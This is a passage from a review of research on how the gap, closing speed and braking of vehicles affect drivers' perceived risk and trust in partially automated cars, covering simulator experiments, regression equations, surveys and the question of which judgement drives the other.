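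The median best match came 0.4 s before perceived risk for pupils and 2.5 s after it for heart rate, but the results for single events don't support a sequence in which the pupils widen, the person feels at risk and then the heart speeds up. The match was better than chance in only four events for pupils and three for heart rate. In the four pupil events, the response came between 0.4 s before perceived risk and 1.1 s after it. In the three heart-rate events, one response came 1.1 s before perceived risk and the other two came at the same time as it. The median delay of 2.5 s for heart rate comes from the events where the match could have been a coincidence, and in three of those the best match lay at the 3 s limit of the search.

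The pupil result is the more believable of the two because a few tenths of a second is about how long someone might need to notice a feeling and press a sensor. However, pupils also widen with mental effort, and continuously reporting perceived risk takes some effort.

These comparisons concern only timing, because He, Li and colleagues first put every trace on the same scale. Neither pupil size nor heart rate was a good measure of how much risk people perceived. In the original analysis of the simulator data, He and colleagues found that a person's pupils did not widen more in events that person rated riskier (r = 0.03). Heart rate rose after the events, but no more after critical ones than after mild ones.

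## Do gap and closing speed change trust as well?

After every encounter, He and colleagues asked participants how dangerous it had been and then how much they trusted the car. These were the 25 people whose sensor readings supplied the shapes of the risk curves. The experiment therefore shows how a short or shrinking gap affected both judgements in the same people.

### Twenty encounters on a simulated motorway

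The participants were between 24 and 76 years old and had held a driving licence for 3 to 55 years. Sixteen of them had never used ACC or lane centring. All the participants sat in a stationary simulator with a wide curved screen and supervised a Level 2 system that drove at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane. They could override it with the pedals but not with the steering wheel.

He and colleagues designed ten types of encounter. In nine of them, a car came up an on-ramp, passed the participant's automated car and moved in 5, 15 or 25 m ahead of it. The automation treated the merging car as the new lead car only once that car's centre had crossed the lane line, a late reaction that the researchers considered typical of current systems. At that moment the car further ahead braked to 60 km/h, at 2, 5 or 8 m/s², and the merging car braked too. In the tenth type, no car merged, and a lead car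 25 m ahead braked at 8 m/s². Each participant experienced every type twice in a single drive, with the encounters in random order and about a minute apart. The design included no automation failures.

In all these encounters, the smallest THW was well below the headway of about 1.9 s at which people in the steady-following experiments began to feel at risk. It was about 0.8 s when the car merged 25 m ahead, 0.48 s at 15 m and 0.22 s at 5 m. Harder braking barely changed these figures, except that the strongest braking cut the 5 m figure to 0.14 s.

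The experiment set the gap and the braking directly, but not the closing speed. All the cars had been travelling at about 100 km/h, so the closing speed depended mostly on the braking and on how quickly the automation or the participant responded.

### Two equations

He and colleagues fitted an equation to each set of ratings by stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time until the fit stops improving significantly. Both ratings run from 0 to 10.

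perceived risk = 9.384 − 2.473 × ln(smallest gap) + 0.201 × braking − 0.038 × years licensed + 0.470 × woman

trust = 8.780 − 6.265 ÷ (smallest TTC) − 0.125 × braking + 0.016 × years licensed + 0.372 × repeat

The gap is in metres, TTC in seconds and braking in m/s². "Woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and "repeat" is 0 the first time a person meets a type of encounter and 1 the second time. (The paper enters braking as a negative acceleration, so the signs of that term are the other way round there.)

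- Because perceived risk depends on the logarithm of the gap, every halving of the gap adds the same amount, 2.473 × ln 2, or about 1.7 points. Shrinking the smallest gap from 25 to 5 m adds 4 points.
- Trust depends on 1/TTC. When the smallest TTC falls from 10 to 5 s, trust drops by 0.6 points, and a further fall to 2.5 s costs another 1.3.
- Braking at 8 instead of 2 m/s² adds 1.2 points of perceived risk and takes away 0.75 points of trust, on top of what it does to the gap and TTC.
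- Twenty more years with a licence lower perceived risk by about 0.8 points and raise trust by 0.3.
- Women's risk ratings are about half a point higher than men's. Gender does not appear in the trust equation.
- Trust is 0.37 points higher the second time around. Repetition does not appear in the risk equation.

Take a man who has been driving for ten years and meets one of these encounters for the first time. The merging car brakes at 5 m/s², the gap shrinks to 12 m at its smallest, and the smallest TTC is 4 s. The equations give

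perceived risk = 9.38 − 6.15 + 1.01 − 0.38 = 3.9

trust = 8.78 − 1.57 − 0.63 + 0.16 = 6.7

The next table keeps everything else the same and changes the gap and TTC together.

| Smallest gap | Smallest TTC | Perceived risk | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 8 s | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| 12 m | 4 s | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 6 m | 2 s | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Perceived risk rises by 1.7 points with each halving. Trust falls by 0.8 points with the first halving and 1.6 with the second, and a third would lower it by another 3.1. So trust hardly responds to mild encounters, then falls steeply as a collision gets closer. The raw ratings follow the same pattern. Twelve of the 25 people rated their trust at 7 or more after every type of encounter except the harshest, a merge at 5 m followed by braking at 8 m/s². Across all ratings, the standard deviation was 1.8 points for trust and 2.6 for perceived risk.

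The exact shape of the trust curve is less certain than the equation makes it look. He and colleagues chose the logarithm and the inverse after plotting the average ratings for each encounter, and the harshest merge probably strongly influenced the choice for trust. The equation also fails at TTCs below about 0.7 s, where it gives negative trust.

One explanation for the difference is that the trust question was about the automation's performance, not the danger. When another driver merges 5 m ahead, that driver creates the danger. If the automated car then brakes in good time, the person has little reason to trust it less.

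### Gap, headway or time to collision?

Taken literally, the two equations imply that perceived risk depends on the gap but not on closing speed, and that trust falls only when the car is closing on the one ahead. The trust equation includes the gap only as part of time to collision (TTC), so it predicts that people lose no trust in a car that stays 5 m behind another.

The data can't support that reading, because the measures were nearly interchangeable in this experiment. A car that merged close ahead left a small gap, a short THW and a short TTC together. The logarithms of the smallest gap, THW and TTC all correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher. He and colleagues therefore included only one of them in each equation, then tried the others in its place. The appendix to He's thesis gives the resulting R², the share of the variation in single ratings that each version explains.

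| Measure of closeness in the equation | R² for perceived risk | R² for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Smallest THW | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Smallest TTC | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gap at the moment of merging | 0.43 | 0.26 |

The choice of measure makes little difference to the equation for perceived risk. Even the merging distance, which the experimenters fixed in advance, does nearly as well as the smallest gap. He and colleagues describe the loss from swapping measures as slight for trust too, but it is larger than for perceived risk. Removing TTC from the trust equation reduces the variation it explains by between a fifth and more than a third. The inverses used for trust are also less tightly correlated than the logarithms (0.84 between 1/gap and 1/TTC), which makes their effects easier to separate.

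This is some evidence that trust depends more on closing speed than perceived risk does. But TTC also had an advantage as a predictor because it depends partly on what the participant did. 1/TTC correlated much more strongly with how hard participants pressed the brake (0.69) than 1/gap did (0.34), and people who braked also trusted the car less. TTC may therefore have partly reflected drivers' distrust as well as how threatening the encounter was. When He and colleagues added participants' braking to the trust equation, the coefficient of 1/TTC shrank from 6.3 to 5.5, so braking accounts for only a small part of its effect.

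The effect of the lead car's braking strength is easier to interpret, because the experiment varied it independently of the merging distance. Braking strength contributed to both ratings even when the equation already included the gap or TTC. He et al. knew of no earlier study that had found this. But braking strength mattered much less than distance, as in the later online survey.

To separate the effect of the gap from that of closing speed, a study would need some encounters with a short gap and slow closing, and others with a long gap and fast closing. A later section covers such designs.

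### Typical ratings and one person's rating

The equations from He and colleagues fit the average rating for each of the 20 encounters much better than they fit individual ratings. For the averages, R² is 0.94 for perceived risk and 0.86 for trust, with typical errors of 0.4 and 0.3 points. For individual ratings, R² is 0.49 and 0.42, with typical errors of 1.8 and 1.5 points.

The higher figures measure how well an equation predicts a group's average rating of an encounter, and the lower figures measure how well it predicts one person's rating. Averaging over more than twenty people removes most of the differences between them, along with the moment-to-moment variation in each person's answers. For trust, the equation doesn't predict individual ratings very well. Guessing the overall average every time would give a typical error of 1.8 points, and knowing the TTC, the braking and the driver's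 experience reduces that error by less than a fifth.

The motion of the cars accounts for most of the variation in single ratings that the equations explain. The smallest gap alone accounts for 40% of the variation in perceived risk, and the other three terms add 9 percentage points. The smallest time to collision (TTC) alone accounts for 36% of the variation in trust, and the other three terms add 6 points.

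The p-values for personal characteristics overstate the evidence. The regression treats the 428 ratings as independent, but only 22 people gave them, and a person's gender and driving experience are the same in all their ratings. Gender is also no longer statistically significant when TTC replaces the smallest gap or age replaces years licensed. According to the paper, six of the 25 participants were women, but an analysis in He's thesis counts nine.

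He also fitted separate equations for each person. Halving the gap raised perceived risk by 0.9 to 2.6 points, depending on the person. The effect on trust varied far more. A fall in the smallest TTC from 5 to 2.5 s lowered one participant's trust by 3.0 points and another's by only 0.2. One participant rated their trust 8 or 9 throughout, so no equation could predict it better than chance.

He and colleagues tested the risk equation on a later run of the experiment with five people and got an R² of 0.36 and a typical error of 2.4 points. Three of the five had already taken part in the main experiment, so the test was hardly independent. The researchers did not test the trust equation in the same way. The cars' motion data and the ratings are available for further analysis in an open dataset from He.

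Researchers could test whether trust carries over from one encounter to the next. The trust equation calculates trust from only the latest encounter, plus a small bonus for repetition. If a frightening merge lowers trust for several minutes, the rating after the gentle merge that follows should be lower than the equation predicts. The random order of encounters spreads such effects evenly, so they would not distort the averages, but they would make single ratings harder to predict.

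### The encounters that went wrong

In the harshest merge, three participants ended up almost touching the car ahead, and one of them regarded it as a collision. He and colleagues attribute this to the participants' own braking and to random variation in the simulated control of the car. They excluded all ratings from these three people from the regressions, along with 12 ratings that were far from the others for the same encounter, which reduced the total from 500 to 428.

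It makes sense to exclude near-crashes that the experiment did not intend, but these cases would have been the most informative about trust. The three excluded participants can be identified in the thesis because it gives no personal equations for them. Their trust followed their perceived risk unusually closely, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. The participant who reported a crash was one of only two who trusted the automation less after the whole drive than before it. The trust equation therefore applies to close encounters that the car handled. As He and colleagues acknowledge, it can't predict how much trust would fall after a crash or a failure to brake.

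### How closely trust follows perceived risk

People trusted the automated vehicle less after encounters they rated as more dangerous. The correlation between perceived risk and trust was −0.92 across the averages for the 20 encounters (84% shared variation). Across single encounters, it was −0.65 (42% shared variation) after removing the differences between people in their general level of risk and trust. These correlations don't show whether risk shapes trust or the reverse, which the next section covers.

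The link between perceived risk and trust is even less consistent for individuals. The correlation was significant in 13 of the 25 participants and, according to He's thesis, negative in only 12 of them. The thirteenth trusted the car more after encounters they rated as more dangerous (r = 0.50), perhaps because they had seen it handle them.

With 20 pairs of ratings, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to be significant. He and colleagues attribute the non-significant correlations to how little some people's trust varied, which fits most cases. But two of the three participants whose trust varied most also had no significant correlation, so something other than perceived risk must have changed their trust. High perceived risk also doesn't always come with low trust. The participant who rated the encounters as the most dangerous, at 6.6 on average, still gave the automation an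 average trust rating of 7.9.

Whether a car had merged made no detectable difference to either rating. This result rests on little evidence, because only one type of encounter involved braking without merging. The fair comparison is with the merge at the same distance and braking (25 m and 8 m/s²), and the smallest THW was almost equal in the two encounters (0.85 and 0.80 s). At that distance, people seem to have responded to how close the car was, not how it got there. The experiment can't show whether the same is true at 5 m.

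### Does trust grow with practice?

Trust was on average 0.37 points higher the second time people met an encounter, but perceived risk was not reliably lower. People apparently still found the merges dangerous but became more confident that the car would handle them. The change in trust varied widely between people. In the personal equations, repetition matters for only six people, raising trust in five and lowering it in one.

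In questionnaires, participants' trust ratings also rose, from 6.8 out of 10 before the drive to 7.9 after it. But participants were no more willing to hand over control (6.6 both times) and hardly more willing to eat, drink or check a phone while the system was on (4.4 before and 4.6 after). If trust means willingness to be vulnerable, the question about handing over control measures it more closely than the question about trust itself. Participants may have thought better of the car without being more willing to depend on it.

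The rise in trust also happened under favourable conditions. The automation braked successfully 20 times in about 20 minutes, sometimes a few metres behind another car, and most participants had never used such a system. Their trust may have come to match the simulated car's abilities better, but an equally reassuring drive in a car with a hidden weakness would have raised it too.

### Signs of distrust other than ratings

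Braking is the clearest sign that a driver has stopped relying on the car. Only seven of the 25 participants ever braked. They rated most encounters as more dangerous than the others did and trusted the automation less. He and colleagues suggest that this lower trust may have been well calibrated, since these drivers were monitoring actively. Within single encounters, harder braking was associated with higher perceived risk after controlling for the other predictors (p = 0.012), but its association with trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

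The other 18 people never braked, even when a car merged 5 m ahead and then braked hard. The reason could be trust, knowing they were in a simulator, or slow reactions. Braking therefore identifies some of the people who distrust the automation, but not braking is weak evidence that someone trusts it.

Physiological signals were less useful, and He and colleagues compared them only with perceived risk, not trust. Skin conductance fell outside the device's range for all but two people. Averaged over all participants, the pupil trace closely followed the risk trace in the harshest merge (correlations of 0.86 and 0.83 in its two runs), but not when a car braked without a merge (−0.07 and −0.26). Heart rate rose after the encounters whether or not people spoke their ratings aloud, so talking did not cause the rise.

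The pressure sensor gave a better record of perceived risk. Averaged over participants, its peak in each encounter correlated at 0.98 with the spoken rating that followed. The experiment had no such sensor for trust, so it shows how much trust people had left after an encounter, but not when they lost it. According to *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025), questionnaires can also interfere with the driving task. Asking people to update a trust rating throughout the drive would probably interfere more, and some of the Delft participants already forgot to press the sensor for risk.

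### Cut-ins and braking in other experiments

An early experiment on trust in ACC used a single cut-in, in which a truck pulled in ahead of a simulated car whose ACC was set to 130 km/h and a THW of 1.5 s. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) describes how the drivers split into two groups. One group braked before the truck had entered their lane and reported high trust in their interaction with the ACC, but not in the ACC itself. The other group braked only when the truck was already in front of them and trusted the ACC more. Walker and colleagues see this late braking as a sign of too much trust, because drivers should not rely on ACC in a hazardous situation.

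The cut-in was the same for everyone, so this experiment can't show that a smaller gap lowers trust. It suggests that trust affects how far drivers let a gap shrink before they step in. If so, the smallest gap and TTC in an encounter are partly results of trust, which complicates any equation that uses them to predict trust and may affect the one from Delft.

Walker and colleagues asked 106 employees of the Dutch ministry of infrastructure to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they trusted a Level 2 car to handle twelve situations without them taking over. The participants then drove for about 20 minutes and rode as passengers in 2016 models from Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo, on motorways, urban roads and rural roads. They answered the same questions immediately afterwards and again two weeks later.

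Trust that the car could follow another in ordinary traffic rose from 4.2 to 4.6, and trust that it could handle a lead car braking hard also rose. Trust did not change significantly for a much slower car merging from the right. It fell from 3.6 to 2.8 for motorway curves, where the cars sometimes drifted out of their lane, and also fell for situations nobody had met on the drive, such as a deer crossing the road.

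So people who had watched these cars manage the gap to a lead car came to trust them more with that task and less with others, which Walker and colleagues interpret as better calibration. But the questions were about imagined situations and did not specify the gap or closing speed. The results show that trust in a car's following depends on experience with it, but they do not show how much a particular gap lowers that trust.

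### A follow-up with the same merges

The study that most closely checks the Delft results used the same simulator. Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Designing user interfaces for partially automated Vehicles*, had 22 drivers supervise a Level 2 car while other vehicles merged 5 or 25 m ahead. The car either braked at 2 or 8 m/s², or moved into the next lane, overtook and moved back. Each person drove five times, with eight merges per drive, and rated trust and perceived risk after every merge.

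Merging distance had a large effect on trust. After setting aside the other factors, it accounted for 81% of the remaining variation in trust and 90% in perceived risk. The harshest combination, 5 m and 8 m/s², received the lowest trust and the highest perceived risk, and the mildest, 25 m and 2 m/s², received the highest trust and the lowest perceived risk. Kim and colleagues list the trust question before the risk question, the opposite order to the first experiment. Trust was still lower when perceived risk was higher, so this pattern does not depend on people having just rated the danger.

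The difference in risk and trust ratings between mild and hard braking was also much greater at 5 m than at 25 m. An equation based on 1/TTC would predict this for trust, because the same closing speed produces a much shorter TTC when the gap is small. The risk equation adds the effects of braking and gap, so it captures their interaction only to the extent that hard braking reduces the smallest gap further. Multiplying the two effects would probably have given a better fit.

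When the automated car changed lanes, trust was similar to that after mild braking, even with a 5 m gap. The merging car behaved the same way in both cases, so how the automation dealt with the short gap mattered less here than whether it had to brake hard.

The five drives differed in what a display and a voice told the driver, from nothing to announcements of the merging car and of the automated car's next move. The fullest version produced the highest trust, but the interface accounted for 20% of the remaining variation in trust, compared with 81% for the merging distance. In the harshest merge, the interface's effect was not significant (p = 0.054). Telling people what the car is about to do can therefore raise trust somewhat, but does not make up for a gap of a few metres.

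Braking was more common than in the first experiment. Fourteen of the 22 drivers braked at least once, always in the harshest merge. Eight never braked, and the eight who braked in all five drives had lower trust and higher perceived risk. The display made almost no difference to who braked.

### Driving style and steady headway

Two studies from 2026 tested how a car's driving affects trust, but neither varied the gap on its own. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) put 13 people in a simulated car that drove normally, aggressively or hesitantly. The aggressive car braked late, cornered too fast and touched the kerb. The hesitant one braked too early, crept along and stopped for too long. Aggressive driving lowered trust significantly, while hesitant driving did not (p = 0.77). This fits the idea that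 a shrinking gap lowers trust and an unnecessarily long one lowers it little. With so few people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust in the hesitant car, and touching the kerb may have lowered trust more than the late braking did.

The other study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), found in an exploratory analysis of partially automated driving that trust tended to be higher when overtaking took longer. The researchers warn that this link may be specific to their scenario, where taking longer to overtake may have felt safer.

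All these encounters involved something happening ahead. In steady following, the trust equation from Delft predicts no loss of trust at any distance. Saljoqi and colleagues came closest to testing this. Their participants set the ACC headway they preferred, then had to choose one of three presets. Perceived safety fell when the presets did not match their preference, while trust rose as they gained experience with ACC. A headway that feels wrong can therefore make people feel less safe without lowering their trust, at least in a short session where the car does nothing alarming. Since the presets came last, growing familiarity may have hidden a small loss of trust.

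## Does perceived risk lower trust, or does low trust raise perceived risk?

In the merging experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted the car less after merges they found more dangerous. The danger they felt may have lowered their trust. Or the car's late braking may have lowered their trust first, making the merge feel more dangerous. The gap and the braking may instead have affected trust and perceived risk separately.

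If perceived risk lowers trust, a carmaker could win trust by making its cars keep longer gaps, whereas if low trust raises perceived risk, the same short gap should feel less dangerous once people have learned what the car can do.

### Risk first, trust first, or both

Several survey studies treat perceived risk, or its opposite, perceived safety, as a cause of trust. On this view, someone who sees the gap shrink feels in danger and so trusts the vehicle less. Nordhoff and colleagues modelled trust as a result of perceived safety, as did a 2019 study they cite by Zoellick and colleagues. In *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed 277 drivers waiting at car maintenance shops in Hefei. Drivers who perceived more risk tended to trust automated cars less, and those with less trust were more inclined to take over from one.

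Li, Holthausen and colleagues (2019), in *No Risk No Trust*, call perceived risk an unavoidable but underrated part of assessing trust. Because risk is part of the definition of trust, this is a different claim from saying that perceived risk lowers trust, though it is sometimes taken as support for that view. People could still trust a car a great deal in a situation they find dangerous, as one of He's participants did.

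The opposite view is that low trust raises perceived risk. A passenger can't inspect the braking system in the few seconds before a possible crash, so they judge the danger partly from what they already believe about the car. With 5 s to collision, a passenger who doubts that the car will brake expects a crash where one who is sure it will sees a routine manoeuvre. Xu and colleagues modelled trust as an influence on perceived safety and tested the model with a field experiment in 2018. Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite research suggesting that a more trustworthy system lowers perceived risk. Trust could also work through attention, since a person who trusts the car may be looking at a phone while the gap shrinks.

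Perceived risk and trust could each affect the other. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) describes trust and reliance as a feedback loop. What people see the automation do changes their trust, which affects how much they rely on it, and that reliance shapes what they experience next. Perceived risk would fit into this loop because a frightening merge would lower trust, which would make the next merge more frightening.

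It is also possible that neither trust nor perceived risk causes the other. Petersen and colleagues mention research on teams in which people were willing to take a risk if their trust exceeded the risk they perceived. On that account, people make the two judgements separately and weigh them against each other when deciding whether to rely on the car.

### Why surveys can't settle the order

The surveys use path models, also called structural equation models. The researcher draws arrows between the variables and chooses which way each one points. A computer then finds the arrow strengths that best reproduce the correlations in the answers.

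Nordhoff and colleagues collected their answers between November 2020 and January 2021 at Tesla charging stations, in owners' clubs and online forums, and among Toyota employees. Just over 600 people rated each statement about trust and safety. The trust score combined three statements: that the car could keep its speed and distance, that it could stay centred in its lane, and that the driver could trust it in general. The perceived safety score combined statements about feeling safe, relaxed and anxious. The arrow from perceived safety to trust had a strength of 0.69, meaning that someone whose perceived safety was one standard deviation above average would typically have trust 0.69 standard deviations above average.

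With only these two variables, turning the arrow around gives exactly the same number and an equally good fit. A third variable can sometimes help, and this survey had one, which was how often people used the automation. Once the model took trust into account, perceived safety added nothing to the prediction of use. Three different stories fit that pattern:

- Feeling safe makes people trust the car, and trust makes them use it.
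- Trust makes people feel safe, and separately makes them use the car.
- Using the car builds trust, and trust makes people feel safe.

The pattern counts against some other models, such as one where perceived safety affects use directly and trust plays no part. But it can't distinguish between perceived risk lowering trust and low trust raising perceived risk. Smooth driving could also improve ratings of both trust and perceived safety without either affecting the other.

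Another problem is that the questions overlap. Nordhoff and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may take safety and trust to mean much the same thing. Feng and colleagues measured trust with a single question about trust in the *safety* of automated driving, so worry about crashes partly determined the answer. Nordhoff and colleagues also had to drop the statement about being unwilling to hand over control, because it didn't fit well enough with the other trust statements. That statement was one of the closest to the definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable, and the remaining ones were mostly about the car's abilities.

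Nordhoff and colleagues recommend making cars feel safer to promote trust, although they say their survey can't prove whether perceived risk lowers trust or low trust raises perceived risk. They suggest tracking both over time as the automation's performance and the danger of the situation vary.

### Changing what people believe beforehand

An experiment can test the direction of the effect by changing one variable and measuring the other. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, tried this with 70 people, mostly students and young adults. They told one group that self-driving vehicles have 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. They told a second group that human error causes 94% of serious crashes and that self-driving vehicles could remove that error. A third group got no information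 about risk.

Everyone then watched recordings of two real automated rides on a desktop screen, in random order. In one ride, the car could not get through a construction zone, a remote support team gave it wrong guidance, and the passenger got no clear explanation. In the other, the car made no errors. The table shows the average ratings after each ride, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Information beforehand | Perceived risk, no errors | Perceived risk, errors | Trust, no errors | Trust, errors |
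|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.86 | 5.40 | 5.18 | 3.39 |
| High risk | 3.94 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 3.22 |
| Low risk | 3.66 | 4.99 | 5.35 | 3.49 |

The errors raised perceived risk by about 1.4 points and lowered trust by about 1.85. Before the rides, the information had led to large differences in trust between the three groups, but it had almost no effect on perceived risk or trust when people rated the rides.

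Avetisyan and colleagues' data support the conclusion that the car's performance affects trust more than what people have heard about risk. They conclude more broadly that performance matters more for trust than risk perception does. But the information didn't reliably change the perceived risk that people reported after the rides (p = 0.56), so the experiment can't show how a change in perceived risk would affect trust. They also used a measure of trust to check whether the information had worked, which assumes that perceived risk affects trust.

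The errors changed both ratings, so we can't tell from them which rating influenced the other either. Avetisyan and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the errors' effect on trust passed through an emotion. They first estimated how much the errors changed the emotion, then how strongly the emotion was related to trust when the car's performance was held constant. Together, these estimates give the indirect part of the effect, and the rest is direct.

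They did this for four groups of emotions. Of the 1.85 points of trust, 47% passed through confidence, 18% through anxiety and 11% through hostility, while loneliness played no detectable part. These shares can't be added up because they come from separate analyses of overlapping emotions.

The result for confidence is hard to interpret because that group of emotions includes feeling "confident" and "secure", which are close to trust and perceived safety. People also rated their emotions and trust at the same point, after each ride, so the analysis would produce much the same figures if the errors first lowered trust and the loss of trust then made people feel less confident. Anxiety, which covers feeling nervous and afraid, is the group of emotions closest to perceived risk. Avetisyan and colleagues did not test whether ratings of perceived risk were the step between the errors and trust,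 which would have addressed this section's question more directly. That test would have had a similar problem, because one of the six items in their trust scale is about risk.

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on whether low trust raises perceived risk. The experiment set people's initial trust high or low and also varied the system's accuracy. Initial trust affected only two of the six items on the same trust scale (p = 0.045 and 0.040). The fourth item, which is the one about risk if the scale's usual order was kept, did not differ. If low trust made situations feel much riskier, that item should have differed. But the sample was small and the manipulation barely changed the other items, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

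### Danger from the road and danger from the car

Experiments that make the drive itself more dangerous have more striking results, but the results depend on where the danger comes from. Petersen and colleagues distinguished internal risk, which comes from uncertainty about the automation, from external risk, which comes from uncertainty about the driving situation.

The 36 participants sat in a simulated car that steered, held its speed and could make an emergency stop, while they searched for a letter on a touchscreen. Stationary vehicles occasionally appeared on the road, and a voice told the driver whether to take control. The warnings were always right in half of the drives, while 3 out of 10 were false alarms in the other half. Fog in half of the drives cut visibility from about 300 m to 150 m, so drivers could see a stopped vehicle 7 s before reaching it instead of 14 s. Each participant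 drove all four combinations of warning accuracy and visibility.

The false alarms lowered trust, and the fog made little difference. This was a preliminary analysis of 27 people's answers, but Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior*, also found that low reliability reduced trust and low visibility did not. Their experiment had the same design and 37 drivers.

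A false alarm doesn't make a crash more likely the way a missed hazard would. Trust therefore fell because the system was performing badly, and it probably would have fallen even if nobody had felt in greater danger. Fog made the road more dangerous, but the warnings still arrived on time, just before each stopped vehicle came into view, so drivers had no reason to think the system was any worse. Petersen and colleagues had even expected that external risk might raise trust, because people who feel vulnerable need more help.

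The trust questions may have contributed to the difference. Participants judged how competent, predictable, consistent and dependable the automation was, and whether it did the job it was designed to do. Fog gives people little reason to change those judgments. Asking whether they would let the car drive on unsupervised might have produced a different result.

Ebinger and colleagues' results at first seem to show the opposite. Forty people drove a simulated motorway with Level 3 automation and could watch YouTube videos during the drive. The first drive was sunny and uneventful, and the second was meant to be riskier. From the first drive to the second, average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 7, manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive, and the share of time people spent looking at the videos fell from 42% to 27%.

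However, the riskier drive combined three changes. Heavy rain reduced visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants were told that half their pay depended on how well they drove. The rain is an external risk. The swerves are a fault of the automation, and they suggest that it might leave the lane. The pay rule makes mistakes more costly without changing the road or the car. The experiment can't show which of the three lowered trust, but the swerves are the most likely cause given what Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found about visibility.

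The study didn't measure perceived risk either, so it shows that a riskier drive lowers trust, but not that feeling at risk is the reason. The sunny drive also always came first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that the order can't explain the drop in trust, because trust usually grows with use and should have been higher in the second drive. That is reasonable, though boredom or tiredness after the first drive could have lowered trust.

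In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) asked drivers how much they trusted the situation and, separately, how much they trusted the automation. Trust in the situation was 8.2% higher, which they attributed to drivers' confidence in themselves. Neither driving conditions nor conflicts between the driver and the system affected trust in the automation, yet drivers were less comfortable using it at roundabouts and in unstable traffic. Drivers seem able to judge a situation unsuitable for the automation without trusting the automation less.

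It therefore matters what a question about "risk" or "trust" refers to. Fog, a roundabout or a reckless driver may make a moment feel dangerous without much changing people's trust in the automation. Trust falls when people blame the car for the danger, and it can also fall when the car makes a harmless mistake.

### Who made the gap short?

A short gap can be either kind of danger, because another driver can create it by cutting in 8 m ahead, or the automated car's control system can create it by closing up to 8 m. The gap, the closing speed and the view through the windscreen could be identical in both cases. On the reasoning above, perceived risk should be similar, but trust should fall more when the control system created the gap.

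The merging experiments used only the first kind of gap. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the second. In this study, a simulated Level 3 car followed another at 56–61 km/h and at some point began to follow more closely, without notice to the driver. When the lead car slowed down, the automated car could get too close. In half of the drives a visual warning to brake then appeared, and in the other half none did. Traffic was light or heavy. Of 72 participants, 50 had valid data.

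Trust fell sharply. Before the session, 74% agreed they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards 28% did. The share who thought such a vehicle safer than manual driving fell from 58% to 24%. People's wish to drive manually did not change reliably.

The ratings after single drives, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what people held against the car:

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
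| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

The car made the same error in all four conditions. In light traffic, trust was about one point higher with a warning than without one, perhaps because the warning showed that the system had detected the problem. Heavy traffic lowered trust only when a warning appeared. So external dangers such as heavy traffic can affect trust in the automation, at least when the car is already making an error.

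The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper gives the normal following distance as a TTC of more than 7 s and the reduced one as 3.5 s, but a car that keeps a steady gap has no TTC. If the 3.5 s was a time headway, the gap was about 55 to 60 m, which the participants in the steady-following experiments would have found comfortable. In that case, the loss of trust came mainly from what happened when the lead car slowed. Every drive also included a failure, so part of the drop in trust could come from the simulator or from repeated exposure to near-crashes.

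None of these experiments compared the gap left by a cut-in with a gap of the same size that the automated car had chosen. The falls in trust can't be compared directly across studies because the cars, speeds and trust questions differed.

The two kinds of gap are also hard to separate. In a cut-in, the other driver creates the short gap, but the automated car's response determines how long it stays short. In the merging experiment the automation reacted late, and a participant who noticed could reasonably blame it for part of the danger. This may be one reason trust fell there at all. Kim and colleagues' finding that trust was higher when the car changed lanes than when it braked hard also fits this explanation.

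### Trust and perceived risk over time

If the two judgements affect each other, or respond to the same events at different speeds, a single rating after each encounter will not separate them clearly. Ebinger and colleagues asked for trust eight times per drive. In a third drive, the car swerved strongly into the next lane twice, for about 20 s each time, either early or late in the drive. In the group with early failures, trust dropped after the first one. It had started to rise again 10 s after the second one ended, and it recovered fully over the next ratings. Early and late failures reduced trust by about the same share (31% and 35%). Drivers also watched the road more during the failures, but they went back to their videos without the gradual adjustment seen in trust.

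Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) modeled this kind of change with equations in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*. Sixteen people rode through a simulated town in a Level 3 car and could switch the automation on and off. The automation never made an error, though they didn't know that. Construction zones made parts of the route more complex. At some red lights and stop signs, the simulator paused and people rated their trust, their mental workload and the current risk of an accident from 0 to 100.

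For trust, the model calculates each second from the one before:

next trust = a × trust now + b × complexity + c

Complexity is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The constant a describes inertia, b is the effect of the construction zone, and c allows for a steady drift. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form, with their own constants for each person. A change fades slowly when a is close to 1. If a is 0.99, for example, 55% of a change remains a minute after its cause has gone, compared with 5% if a is 0.95.

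Construction zones raised perceived risk and lowered trust. The fitted constants suggest that perceived risk changed fastest and trust slowest, at least for the typical person among the nine whose ratings the model reproduced well. This difference in speed could explain why a frightening moment passes quickly but its effect on trust lasts longer, and it agrees with the slow recovery of trust that Ebinger and colleagues observed.

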